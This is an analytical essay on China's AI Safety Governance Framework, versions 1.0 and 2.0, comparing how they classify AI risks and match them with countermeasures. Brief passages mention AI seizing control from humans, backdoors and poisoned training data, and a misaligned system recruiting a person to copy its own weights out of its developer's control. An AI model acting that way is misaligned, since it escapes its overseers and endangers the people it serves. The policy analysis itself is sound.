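# How China's AI Safety Governance Framework classifies risks: versions 1.0 and 2.0

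## What the frameworks are and who wrote them

The AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架) is a Chinese policy document that classifies the risks of artificial intelligence and matches them with measures against them. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body, released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, with a wider list of risks and a scale of severity. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, as Xinhua reported in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

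### The issuing bodies

Three organisations worked on the first two versions. The most powerful is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI and has issued binding rules on generative AI. The second, TC260, writes technical standards, and some English translations call it the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee. The third, CNCERT/CC, is the national centre for responding to computer emergencies. TC260's full English name ends in "of SAC", for the Standardization Administration of China, the state's standards office, but *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) places both TC260 and CNCERT/CC under the CAC.

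TC260 led the work on version 1.0 and gathered comments from across the Chinese AI community, and the CAC orchestrated the release, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that the launch took place at the CAC's forum during its annual cybersecurity week.

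Both versions carry TC260's name, but CNCERT/CC took over the drafting for version 2.0. According to the CAC's announcement, which Geopolitechs translated, CNCERT/CC organised AI institutions, research institutes and companies to write the text under CAC guidance. The CAC describes the result as a "technical document" of TC260.

The acknowledgements in version 2.0 include Alibaba, Huawei, leading laboratories, universities and the technical institutes closest to government. Sheehan and Singer take this coalition as a sign that the document may serve as a foundation for later policy as well as a technical reference. That seems reasonable, though the acknowledgements don't show who argued for or against including each risk.

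### Legal status

Both versions are guidance. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) sets out what developers, service providers and users "should" do, with no penalty for ignoring it and no effective date. In *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, the lawyer Liza Mark (2024) described the text as non-binding yet helpful.

A standards committee issued the framework, but it is not a national standard. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issue national standards, each with a date when it takes effect. For example, they issued *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services, on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. The framework ranks below such standards. Sheehan and Singer compare it with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US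 National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also voluntary, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding technical standards much faster.

Guidance from a body this close to the regulator still has some force. In an interview about version 3.0 in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that companies have no legal duty to follow the framework, but regulators can assess them against it. He said companies that follow it may also win customers' trust. This is one scholar's account of what regulators can do, not a record of enforcement.

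The CAC may have chosen this form deliberately. According to Geopolitechs, the regulator has been cautious about making new binding rules since it issued its generative AI rules, and it maintains its influence through TC260's annual updates.

The framework's political basis is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping proposed in October 2023. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk governance by a Chinese state-backed research academy, highlights the Initiative's call to prevent risks and to make AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. TC260 opens version 1.0 by saying that the framework is meant to implement the Initiative, and the CAC repeated the connection when version 2.0 came out. The Initiative gives the framework political authority but does not make it law.

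### What "anquan" covers

The Chinese title uses the word *anquan* (安全), which means both safety, as in freedom from accidents and malfunctions, and security, as in protection from attackers and hostile states. English-speaking writers on AI often treat these as separate fields with separate experts. A translator of the framework has to choose between the two English words repeatedly.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and TC260's English text uses both. The title has "AI Safety", one heading has "Safety and security risks", and the principles begin with a vision of "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security". The Chinese text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps that last phrase and uses *anquan* both there and in the title. Mark called the document the AI *Security* Governance Framework, which is also a correct translation.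 TC260's Chinese name contains *anquan* too, in the compound for cybersecurity.

TC260's list of risks looks like several lists combined, but it makes more sense given that the Chinese term *anquan* covers the different ways a country's AI can fail that country. One risk that TC260 attributes to the technology itself is "unreliable output", which means a generative model presents something untrue as fact. The same category includes the risk that "certain countries" may use export restrictions and technology barriers to cut off the supply of chips, software and tools. An English-speaking engineer would probably call hallucination a reliability problem and chip embargoes a trade issue, but in Chinese both are matters of *anquan*.

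The word's broad meaning explains why chip supply is on the list, but not why TC260 classed a foreign embargo among the technology's own flaws. The title could also mislead English readers, because "AI safety" in English often means a narrower concern about advanced systems that cause accidents or escape control. The framework includes that concern among many others, and its title doesn't imply that this concern has priority over the rest.

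### The parts of the document

Version 1.0 starts with TC260's principles: an inclusive but prudent attitude to innovation, quick adjustment as risks change, combined technical and managerial controls, and international openness. The preamble to these principles gives priority to the innovative development of AI and, in the next line, makes preventing risk "the starting point and ultimate goal". TC260 does not explain what should happen when the two conflict.

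Next is a list of 26 risks in two categories. The section after it gives 21 technical countermeasures that an engineer or operator can take, such as filtering training data or tracing what customers use a system for. Ten "comprehensive governance measures" follow for the state, industry and society at large. They include registering AI systems above a certain computing threshold, labelling AI output, sharing information about incidents and training specialists.

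The main text ends with 35 guidelines for four groups. Developers should be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version. Service providers should report security incidents to the authorities. Users in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. The advice to the general public is more modest and includes reading the terms of service.

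A closing table ties the parts together by setting measures beside each risk. Three of its rows, with the clause numbers written out, look like this:

| Risk | Technical countermeasure | Governance measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable output | Improve explainability; adopt secure development standards | Research on explainability; a responsible system for research and application |
| Supply chain security | Check the chips, software and tools that a system depends on; repair flaws promptly | Stronger AI supply chains; shared information and emergency response |
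| Economic and social risks from AI failures in fields such as finance, energy and transport | Trace the end use of AI systems | Five measures common to all application risks |

Each risk has its own technical entry, but the governance measures apply to whole groups of risks. All 13 risks in the application category share the same five measures, from tiered management to international cooperation.

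The technical column is coarse as well. Six risks come from models and algorithms, and for five of them TC260 cites the same clause on secure development standards. The last row above oddly matches a risk that includes mistakes by self-driving cars and medical systems with a clause on end-use tracing, which the drafters wrote to keep AI out of the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction. Perhaps someone mistyped a clause number. Either way, an entry in the right-hand columns does not prove that anyone had worked out a remedy for the risk on the left.

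Version 2.0 keeps this overall structure, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. SESEC, the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China, follows Chinese standards for European readers. The drafters added a third category of risk and a method of grading risk. They also arranged the guidelines by stage of a system's life, from research and development through deployment and operation to use, instead of by reader. Sheehan and Singer also note a new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI.

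Version 1.0 was more practical than Geopolitechs suggests when it describes the change as a step from a "declaration" to an "instruction manual". The article cites the ability to roll a model back to an earlier version as new practical detail, but the 2024 guidelines for developers already included it. Other examples, such as checking third-party tools for vulnerabilities at deployment and keeping logs during operation, do fit version 2.0's arrangement by stages.

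### A domestic or a diplomatic document

Observers have read the framework both as a plan for China's own regulators and as a message to foreign governments. Which reading is right affects how much readers can infer from the list of risks. According to Sheehan and Singer, a text for domestic readers is much more likely to reflect real Chinese thinking and foreshadow standards and regulation than one for foreign readers, which is primarily part of China's AI diplomacy. If the framework is diplomatic, an entry about biological weapons might be there because it is easy to include and looks responsible.

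Some evidence does suggest that the frameworks are aimed at an international audience. Both versions have official English translations. Where TC260 links the framework to Xi's Initiative, it also says it wants consensus among governments. In the last of its ten governance measures, it supports an AI institution within the United Nations framework, cooperation through APEC, the G20 and BRICS, and a larger voice for developing countries. SESEC's *China Releases AI Safety Governance Framework* describes the 2024 version as a neutral "toolbox" well suited to international adoption, but also predicts that new Chinese standards will largely follow that version.

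Chinese media stressed the international side of version 2.0. The state-run Science and Technology Daily covered it in English under the headline *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), and China Daily quoted a commentator, Hong, who saw it as a "China solution" to global AI governance. English-language state media write for foreigners, so their emphasis is weak evidence of what the drafters intended. A CNCERT/CC official's remarks about collaborative governance across borders and cooperation under multilateral mechanisms are stronger evidence, because the CAC included them in its own announcement.

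Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly meant for domestic use. Their best argument is the timing of version 2.0. The CAC had it released at its cybersecurity week, which they call a thoroughly domestic event, even though the UN General Assembly was only a week away. At the UN meetings China instead presented an "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative", which encouraged other countries to spread AI through their economies as China was doing. They add that version 1.0 had already led to Chinese technical standards, and that version 2.0 asks sector regulators to adapt its grading system. They think the framework lets China lead by example abroad but isn't preparation for any particular international agreement.

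The contents of version 1.0 support them. It recommends multi-factor authentication, data backups and system audits, and reminds readers to obey the rules on cross-border data and export control, which a diplomatic text would have little need to do. Geopolitechs adds an institutional reason. It predicts that the CAC will keep to its domestic regulatory system and leave China's representation abroad to a new international AI organisation.

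More recent events have strengthened the case that the framework was written for diplomacy a little. On 15 September 2026, reporters asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, about warnings from American AI researchers. Guo called for global governance under the United Nations and mentioned that Chinese authorities had released version 3.0 the day before, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026). Chinese diplomats therefore use the framework to show that Beijing takes the risks seriously. But they could do that with a document written mainly for Chinese regulators and companies, and the clauses on passwords and backups are hard to explain if it was written mainly for anyone else.

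## Inherent risks and application risks in version 1.0

TC260 sorts the 26 risks in version 1.0 into inherent risks, which come from the technology itself, and application risks, which come from how people use it. It opens the classification by attributing risks to "inherent technical flaws" and to misuse, abuse and malicious use. In its principles, TC260 describes these two origins more loosely as "the technology itself and its application".

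The looser wording includes risks that the stricter one excludes. If a hospital uses a diagnostic system exactly as the manual recommends, it is applying AI but not misusing it. If the system then fails and a patient is harmed, that is an application risk only under the looser wording. Several entries also fit only the looser wording, so it better describes how the framework classifies risks in practice.

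The Chinese word for "inherent" is *neisheng* (内生), which means "arising from within". China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) translates it as "endemic", while *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses "endogenous". The latter lists endogenous and application risks among the categories of version 3.0, so the division has survived two revisions. Version 1.0 has only two categories, inherent and application risks, as SESEC reports. Geopolitechs mistakenly adds a third, derivative risks.

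### The 26 entries

Each branch has 13 entries. TC260 groups inherent risks by the part of the technology that is weak and application risks by the area of life where the harm appears. The table keeps the original section numbers and shortens some of the names.

| Group | Section | Risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent: models and algorithms | 3.1.1(a) | Explainability | Nobody can predict a model's outputs or trace their origin |
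| | 3.1.1(b) | Bias and discrimination | Designers' prejudices or poor data skew the outputs |
| | 3.1.1(c) | Robustness | Changing conditions or malicious interference cause errors |
| | 3.1.1(d) | Stealing and tampering | Outsiders copy or alter a model, or plant a hidden backdoor in it |
| | 3.1.1(e) | Unreliable output | A generative model presents falsehoods as fact |
| | 3.1.1(f) | Adversarial attack | Specially crafted inputs trick a model into errors |
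| Inherent: data | 3.1.2(a) | Illegal collection and use of data | Companies take data without consent or use it improperly |
| | 3.1.2(b) | Improper content and poisoning | Illegal, false or sabotaged training data affects the outputs |
| | 3.1.2(c) | Unregulated data annotation | People who label training data make errors |
| | 3.1.2(d) | Data leakage | Mishandling or attacks expose data |
| Inherent: AI systems | 3.1.3(a) | Defects and backdoors | Attackers exploit flaws in toolkits, interfaces and platforms |
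| | 3.1.3(b) | Computing infrastructure security | Attackers use up computing resources, or threats spread between machines |
| | 3.1.3(c) | Supply chain security | Foreign restrictions cut off chips, software and tools |
| Application: cyberspace | 3.2.1(a) | Information and content safety | AI-generated content spreads false or harmful information |
| | 3.2.1(b) | Confusing facts, misleading users, bypassing authentication | People mistake AI output for genuine material, and fakes defeat face or voice recognition |
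| | 3.2.1(c) | Information leakage through improper use | Staff enter official or business secrets into an AI service |
| | 3.2.1(d) | Abuse for cyberattacks | Attackers automate their work or make it more efficient |
| | 3.2.1(e) | Security flaws spread by model reuse | Products built on a flawed model inherit its flaws |
| Application: real world | 3.2.2(a) | Traditional economic and social security risks | AI failures in fields such as finance, energy or medicine do harm |
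| | 3.2.2(b) | Illegal and criminal activities | Criminals learn techniques, hide their acts or make tools |
| | 3.2.2(c) | Misuse of dual-use items and technologies | Non-experts get help with weapons, and attackers design cyber weapons |
| Application: cognitive | 3.2.3(a) | "Information cocoons" | Tailored services narrow the information people receive |
| | 3.2.3(b) | Cognitive warfare | Propaganda and bots shape public opinion |
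| Application: ethical | 3.2.4(a) | Discrimination and the "intelligence divide" | Organisations profile groups and treat them unequally, and regional gaps grow |
| | 3.2.4(b) | Challenge to traditional social order | AI changes industry and attitudes to work, fertility and education |
| | 3.2.4(c) | Uncontrollable AI | AI acquires resources and tries to seize control from humans |

TC260 did not rank the entries. Careless data labelling and help with a nuclear weapon each take up one line, so the even split between the branches does not show which branch is more dangerous.

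### Cases that fit both branches or neither

Hallucination is both an inherent risk and an application risk. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers asked a search engine's chatbot ten questions about each of 50 common prescription drugs. Of the 500 answers, 54% agreed with the scientific consensus, and experts judged that 22% of the answers they assessed could lead to severe harm or death.

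Version 1.0 classifies a false answer about a drug as an inherent risk, under unreliable output (3.1.1(e)). If a patient acts on the answer and falls ill, the case also seems to belong under the application risk at 3.2.2(a), where TC260 lists hallucinations as a cause of harm to personal safety, even though the patient misused nothing. The case falls under two entries because 3.1.1(e) covers the cause of the harm and 3.2.2(a) covers the harm itself.

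According to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), the framework analyses "the sources and forms of risks". This phrase describes the two branches fairly well, since inherent risk entries mostly name a source of trouble and application risk entries mostly name a form that harm takes. The arrangement would make sense if readers understood that an entry in one branch may name the source of a harm listed in the other.

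Bias fits the rule better. Section 3.1.1(b) covers prejudice that enters a model through its design or data, while 3.2.4(a) covers people who use AI to label groups and then discriminate against them. A lender could discriminate this way even with an accurate model. But TC260 also counts bias that someone introduces "intentionally" as an inherent risk, and it mentions bias or discrimination in four other entries across the two branches.

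Eight of the 13 entries under inherent risks mention attacks, malicious interference or hostile governments. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that malicious use makes something an application risk, which should leave only accidents and limitations in the inherent branch. The list makes more sense if attacks *on* AI are inherent risks, because they exploit weaknesses in a model, its data or its equipment, and attacks *with* AI are application risks. TC260 never states this rule, but it explains why theft, poisoned data and backdoors are listed as inherent risks.

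It also explains, though imperfectly, why foreign export restrictions are listed at 3.1.3(c). Chips are part of an AI system, and an embargo threatens that system from outside. But the weakness lies in China's position in the supply chain rather than in the technology. TC260 itself describes the embargo as the "malicious" conduct of certain countries, and the same chip poses no such risk to a developer in the country imposing the restrictions.

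Conversely, some entries in the application branch don't involve misuse. Section 3.2.1(e) concerns foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other developers adapt for their own products. If the original model has a security flaw, the adapted one may have it too, so the defect is in the technology. Uncontrollable AI, at 3.2.4(c), is also classified as an application risk, although TC260 doesn't describe any user as contributing to it.

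### The two cyberattack entries

TC260 lists cyberattacks with AI twice, both times under application risks. Section 3.2.1(d), under cyberspace risks, covers attackers who use AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities, crack passwords, write malicious code, send phishing emails, scan networks and carry out social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information). Section 3.2.2(c), under real-world risks, mainly covers weapons of mass destruction but also includes "cyber weapons" that find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically and can strike many targets.

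Section 3.2.1(d) exactly describes using a model to find a flaw in widely used hospital software and then to write code that exploits it. Section 3.2.2(c) also describes this if enough hospitals run the software. TC260 doesn't say how many targets, or how much damage, would make an attack tool count as a weapon.

The difference is probably scale. TC260 worries that AI lets less skilled people carry out ordinary cyberattacks and makes defending against them harder, whereas it links cyber weapons to national, economic and public health security. A regulator has good reason to treat a phishing email differently from an attack on a power grid. But the headings "cyberspace" and "real world" mark the difference poorly, since a cyberattack on a hospital affects both.

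Version 1.0 lists attacks on AI systems among the inherent risks. Its material on AI and hacking is spread across both the inherent and application risks, in five of the seven groups.

### Mismatches in the table of countermeasures

In the technical column of the closing table, TC260 cites only measures from the section whose heading matches the risk, such as data measures for data risks. This leaves little choice where a section is short. The cyberspace section has only two measures, and neither deals with criminals who use AI to attack other people.

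The table below gives four poor matches, with a measure from elsewhere in the document that seems closer to the risk.

| Risk | Measure that TC260 cites | A closer match elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse for cyberattacks, 3.2.1(d) | 4.2.1(a): protect the model from interference and tampering while it runs | 4.2.2(a): remove features that people might abuse |
| Confusing facts and bypassing authentication, 3.2.1(b) | 4.2.1(a), as above | 4.1.3(a): label outputs clearly; 4.2.3(c): develop tests for AI-generated content |
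| Economic and social security risks, 3.2.2(a) | 4.2.2(b): trace the end use of AI to prevent uses such as weapons manufacture | 4.2.4(b): emergency controls for AI in key sectors |
| Stealing and tampering, 3.1.1(d) | 4.1.1(b): secure development standards | 4.2.1(a): protect the model from tampering while it runs |

In the cyberattack row, the risk is that attackers will use a model against someone else, but measure 4.2.1(a) protects the model itself from attackers. A criminal who asks an AI service for a phishing email doesn't need to tamper with the service. The measure might help a little, because some attackers manipulate a model to get past its restrictions, and a broad reading of "interference" would cover this. It wouldn't help with a model that has no such restrictions.

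Automated vulnerability discovery appears under both cyberattacks and cyber weapons, but the two entries have different technical remedies. For cyber weapons, TC260 cites both of its measures for real-world risks, under which developers should restrict features that people might abuse and trace how customers use the system. Both measures would also be useful against ordinary cyberattacks.

For economic and social security risks, replacing the cited clause number with another from the same section would not help much. The best fit is measure 4.2.4(b), which provides for emergency controls in government, critical infrastructure and areas that affect public health and safety. But TC260 lists this measure under ethical risks and cites it for uncontrollable AI and the challenge to traditional social order. The table therefore pairs emergency controls with changing attitudes to fertility but not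 with energy supply failures.

For improper content and poisoning in training data, TC260 cites five of the six data measures, 4.1.2(b) to (f). Most of them suit the risk, such as protecting intellectual property and filtering out false data, but (f) covers cross-border data and export controls, so its inclusion looks like a simple mistake.

Besides the measures in the technical column, the framework offers governance measures for application risks. These include stricter control over who uses AI and for what purpose, which would apply to cyberattacks, and rules for labelling AI output, which would help against fakes. But these are tasks for government and industry as a whole. An engineer who looks up a risk in the table to find out what to build may find the wrong measure.

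### The case for the division

The best argument for separating inherent risks from application risks is that different people can reduce them. TC260 says that developers, service providers and users should each take responsibility for AI safety. If a model hallucinates when giving medical advice, its developer can retrain it and the clinic using it can check the advice, but neither can do the other's job. This would justify listing hallucination twice, once for the people who can reduce the errors and once for the people who can limit the damage.

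The guidelines at the end of version 1.0 divide the work similarly. Developers should assess bias and secure their training environments. Service providers should reserve the right in their contracts to cut off customers who misuse a service. Users in key sectors should keep AI under human control and record each time they reject its decisions.

However, TC260 doesn't connect particular guidelines with particular risks, and the branches match the three groups only roughly. For example, supply chain security is an inherent risk, but improving it is also a guideline for users in key sectors. Google's *Risks*, a catalogue of AI security risks, assigns duties more directly by marking each risk with the party responsible for the controls: the company that trains the model, the company that builds products with it, or both. Version 1.0 could have marked its risks this way without dividing them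 into branches.

Version 1.0 classes both hallucination, which is accidental, and data poisoning, which is an attack, as inherent risks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI systems, separates intentional attacks from unintentional failures because they require different skills. Specialists in threat modelling work out what an enemy might do, while quality assurance staff look for ordinary faults. This is a good reason to have two branches, but it doesn't support the ones in version 1.0.

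### The case against it

The main objection to this division is that harm often comes from a sequence of events, which version 1.0 splits between the two categories. For example, an attacker might poison a model's training data (inherent), another company might build a product on that model (application), and the product might then make a dangerous error in a power station (application). Version 1.0 has an entry for each step but doesn't link the entries, so a reader could deal with one and miss the others.

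Other classifications have the same difficulty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides risks by their main cause: people misusing AI, AI systems behaving in unintended ways, or interactions within complex systems. This is meant to show where someone could intervene, which is close to the case for TC260's division. But the paper says that many real risks combine several causes, and cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented risks, many of which didn't fit neatly into a single category.

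Overlap alone is therefore not a serious flaw in version 1.0, and how the drafters dealt with it matters more. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts risks into four groups according to the measures they call for: misuse, misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend), mistakes and structural risks. It states that these groups overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy its own model out of the developer's control. The paper recommends starting with measures for both misuse and misalignment in such a case.

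TC260's table rules out that solution because it matches each risk with measures from only one section. This restriction is a bigger practical problem than the double listings. The drafters could easily have fixed it by citing measures from other sections where they fit, while keeping both branches and all 26 entries.

### A similar scheme from Chinese researchers

The study by Jia and colleagues, published in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal, covers only large language models and doesn't cite TC260's framework. It uses the same Chinese terms for its two branches, *neisheng* (inherent) and *yingyong* (application), but distinguishes them differently. In the study, an inherent risk usually arises without malicious outside interference, while an application risk requires someone to deliberately attack or exploit the system.

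They tested this rule on 523 cases from January 2021 to December 2024. Six language models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, filled in a standard "risk label card" for each case, and human experts reviewed the cards on which the models disagreed. The researchers grouped similar cases into 28 types and assigned each type to a branch, which put 255 cases in the inherent branch and 268 in the application branch. They combined the types into nine broader classes, four inherent and five kinds of attack.

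Many familiar risks change sides under this rule:

| Risk | TC260, version 1.0 | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Inherent | Inherent |
| Biased output | Inherent | Inherent |
| Poisoned training data | Inherent | Application |
| Backdoors | Inherent | Application |
| Adversarial attack | Inherent | Application |
| Theft of a model | Inherent | Application |
| Malicious use of computing resources | Inherent | Application |

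The rule of Jia and colleagues is easier to apply because it depends only on whether someone attacked the system. However, their theory includes mistakes by well-meaning users among application risks, while their sorting of the cases requires a clear intention to attack. As a result, the finished scheme has no obvious place for an employee carelessly pasting company secrets into a chatbot, which is risk 3.2.1(c) in version 1.0.

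The 523 cases also don't show that AI risks naturally fall into two kinds, because the researchers chose the two branches before they sorted the cases. They report that their scheme covers more than 85% of risks and classifies more than 87% correctly. But their results table gives scores of 4.2 and 4.3 out of 5 for coverage and correct classification, and lists 0.85 and 0.87 as measures of agreement between the experts. The percentages may be these agreement figures, in which case they would measure how similar the experts' ratings were, not how many risks the scheme covers or classifies correctly.

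The scheme of Jia and colleagues centres on attacks against language models, so it also gives less space to harm that people do with them. It has no separate classes for cognitive warfare, changes in employment, uncontrollable AI or foreign chip restrictions. The shared vocabulary can therefore mislead readers. If a Chinese company reports that it has dealt with its "application security risks", it may mean that it has protected its model from poisoned data, or that it has stopped customers from using the model for phishing.

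## Derivative risks and the wider list in version 2.0

Version 2.0 adds a third category, derivative risks, to the inherent and application risks in version 1.0. Derivative risks are the wider effects of AI's spread on society and the environment. SESEC's examples are job losses, pressure on energy and other resources, and threats to education and innovation.

### Why the drafters revised the list

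*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the drafters explain the changes in the preface to version 2.0, where they call the past year's advances "beyond expectation" and name two in particular. One was strong reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The other was the release of small, capable open-source models, which made it much easier to set up an AI system.

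The drafters' point about small open models leads to new entries on the list. A company that runs a chatbot can refuse a request or close a customer's account, but the company that built a small model has no control over it once someone downloads it and runs it on their own computer.

Reasoning models explain less of the revision. A model that solves harder problems might replace more workers or give better help to someone building a weapon, but it wouldn't obviously prompt an entry on land and water use. The preface also mentions that understanding of the risks was changing quickly, which probably explains the rest of the revision. Data centres were already using a lot of electricity when version 1.0 came out, but that version did not list this as a risk.

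Geopolitechs also mentions that large models had turned into agents, which carry out tasks with several steps, and that brain-computer interfaces had come closer. None of the risks the newsletter then describes concerns such interfaces. The CAC's announcement makes the revision sound more routine, describing it as part of continuously tracking how risks evolve.

### What changed in the list

Sheehan and Singer say version 2.0 lists "nearly thirty" risks, compared with 26 in version 1.0. The full list is in the bilingual text that the CAC attached to its announcement. The table below shows the 20 risks that SESEC, Jiang, Geopolitechs, and Sheehan and Singer describe, each beside the closest entry in version 1.0.

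| Branch in version 2.0 | Risk | Closest entry in version 1.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Lack of explainability | 3.1.1(a), inherent | Kept |
| | Bias from training data | 3.1.1(b), inherent | Kept |
| | Hallucinated output | 3.1.1(e), inherent | Kept |
| | Adversarial attack | 3.1.1(f), inherent | Kept |
| | Leakage of personal data | 3.1.2(d), inherent | Kept |
| Application | Harmful information content | 3.2.1(a), application | Kept |
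| | Deepfakes that mislead or defraud people | 3.2.1(b), application | Kept |
| | Failures in critical infrastructure | 3.2.2(a), application | Kept |
| | Knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | 3.2.2(c), application | Kept, with more detail |
| | Flaws in chips or software | 3.1.3(a), inherent | Apparently moved |
| Inherent or application | Flaws inherited from foundation models and open-source models | 3.2.1(e), application | Widened to name open-source models |
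| | Easier training of malicious models | None | Added |
| Derivative | Falling demand for labour | A few words in 3.2.4(b) | Added |
| | Pressure on electricity, land and water | None | Added |
| | Weaker independent learning, research and creativity | A few words in 3.2.4(b) | Added |
| | Ethical risks in scientific research | None | Added |
| | Emotional dependence on human-like AI | None | Added |
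| | Amplified bias | 3.2.4(a), application | Apparently moved |
| | Challenge to the traditional social order | 3.2.4(b), application | Moved |
| | AI that becomes self-aware and competes with people for control | 3.2.4(c), application | Moved |

Jiang and SESEC together support the placements in the derivative rows well. Most of the placements in the inherent and application rows are less certain because they depend on the Geopolitechs summary that wrongly gives version 1.0 three categories. That summary probably describes version 2.0 under the wrong label, since it includes data centres' electricity use and students' loss of creativity, which are not among the 26 entries of version 1.0.

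If so, it may also point to another change. Geopolitechs lists flaws in chips and software as an application risk, whereas version 1.0 treated defects in AI systems as inherent risks. The drafters may have moved some or all of the old "AI systems" group into the application branch. That would leave only models and data as inherent risks, which is a clearer definition of what belongs to the technology itself. It might also mean that foreign chip embargoes no longer count as a flaw in AI. The evidence for all this is weak because it rests on one phrase in a mislabelled summary.

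There is much better evidence that the drafters moved the old group of ethical risks. Its three subjects, discrimination, the social order and uncontrollable AI, all reappear among the derivative risks. Jiang quotes Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who said that the new section brings social structures, scientific activity and humanity's long-term survival into AI safety governance. Scientific activity seems to be new. But version 1.0 already covered the social order and the risk of AI seizing control from humans, so the drafters put existing risks on these two subjects into a new category.

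The drafters also seem to have merged or dropped some entries, since the original 26 plus the six additions in the table makes 32, more than "nearly thirty". Perhaps two or three of the additions share an entry. Sheehan and Singer mention emotional dependence and ethical risks in biology and genetics in the same sentence. Otherwise, some of the older risks must no longer have their own entries. Careless data labelling and the theft of models are among the subjects missing from the table, but their absence from a few English summaries is not evidence that the drafters removed them.

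### What makes a risk derivative

SESEC translates the new category's name as "derivative risks from AI applications". By this wording, a derivative risk is a consequence of using AI, so the category does not add a third source of risk beside the technology and its use. Geopolitechs describes the effects as indirect, and Jiang describes them as systemic risks to society as a whole. A derivative risk can therefore be defined as a harm that the use of AI causes indirectly and on a large scale.

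Lost employment is a good test of whether a derivative risk differs from an application risk. Suppose that a translation agency starts using AI for its intended purpose, the software works, and the agency dismisses ten translators. They have lost their jobs without a culprit, such as a criminal who clones someone's voice to steal money, or a fault of the kind engineers can look for when AI causes a power cut. Because nobody misused anything, version 1.0 could have counted the job losses as an application risk only under its looser wording.

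The dismissed translators can look for work at other agencies. If every agency has also dismissed its translators, they will find none. Each translator still suffers an ordinary harm, a lost income, and in that sense derivative risk is the same kind of harm seen across society. But an inspector who checked each agency's use of AI would find nothing wrong. Noticing that the profession was disappearing would require monitoring the labour market as a whole.

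The better argument for a separate category is that these risks need a different response. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with Chinese and foreign contributors, makes a similar distinction in its own classification. It finds that criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems have already done considerable harm, while effects on employment and education are building up gradually. It recommends promptly containing harms that are frequent and spread fast, and continuously monitoring those that accumulate and adjusting to them early.

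Electricity use fits the category even better than employment does. A single chatbot query harms no one and hardly affects the power supply, so the risk comes only from the total number of queries.

Other risks fit the derivative category badly. A single product can make a user emotionally dependent, and its developer can change the design. A single AI system might be enough to cause a loss of human control, and the harm would be direct. The World Internet Conference groups loss of control with catastrophic and existential risks, separate from slow social effects. Version 2.0 classifies both as derivative, although monitoring the labour market has almost nothing in common with stopping a runaway system.

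The definition would also cover some risks that the drafters seem to have placed elsewhere. Propaganda, for example, does much of its damage through repetition across a whole population, yet Wang contrasts the new section with familiar topics such as "cognitive confrontation". The derivative category therefore looks like a sound idea for labour and resources, to which the drafters added what version 1.0 had called ethical risks.

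Adding derivative risks also makes the classification less uniform. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* describes TC260 as organising risks by their source rather than by the area of life they harm. This was roughly true of the two older branches, but the framework distinguishes derivative risks by how far their effects reach. The same events can now reasonably belong to two categories. If criminals use cloned voices so often that people stop trusting phone calls, each fraud is an application risk and the general loss of trust is a derivative one.

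### Falling demand for labour

Version 1.0 mentioned work only in passing, in its entry on the social order. Version 2.0 says, in the translation that Sheehan and Singer quote, that the value of labour "as a production factor is diminished", which leads to "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". Sheehan and Singer call this a marked improvement on the "brief and ambiguous" reference in version 1.0.

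However, version 2.0 also keeps the earlier reference almost word for word, in a passage on the social order that Jiang quotes. It therefore covers employment twice. The older passage is about people's attitudes to work, such as whether a young person still expects a lifelong career, while the newer one is about employers' demand for workers.

Jiang also quotes the reasoning behind the new claim, which uses Marxist vocabulary. According to this reasoning, AI is speeding up changes in the "forces and relations of production", meaning a society's means of producing things and the economic relations between the people involved. Capital, technology and data become more important in the economy, and labour loses value as a result. Employers then need fewer workers of the traditional kind. Jiang introduces the passage as a warning about AI "misuse", but the process it describes doesn't require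 misuse and would happen fastest if every company used AI well.

Version 2.0 describes AI's effect on "traditional labor" as already happening. It is much more cautious about self-aware AI, saying only that nobody can rule it out. But the quoted passage gives no figures and doesn't define "traditional labor." The relevant technology is mostly robots if the term means factory work, but language models matter more if it includes office work. Without a definition, a ministry that wanted to act on the warning would not know which workers to help.

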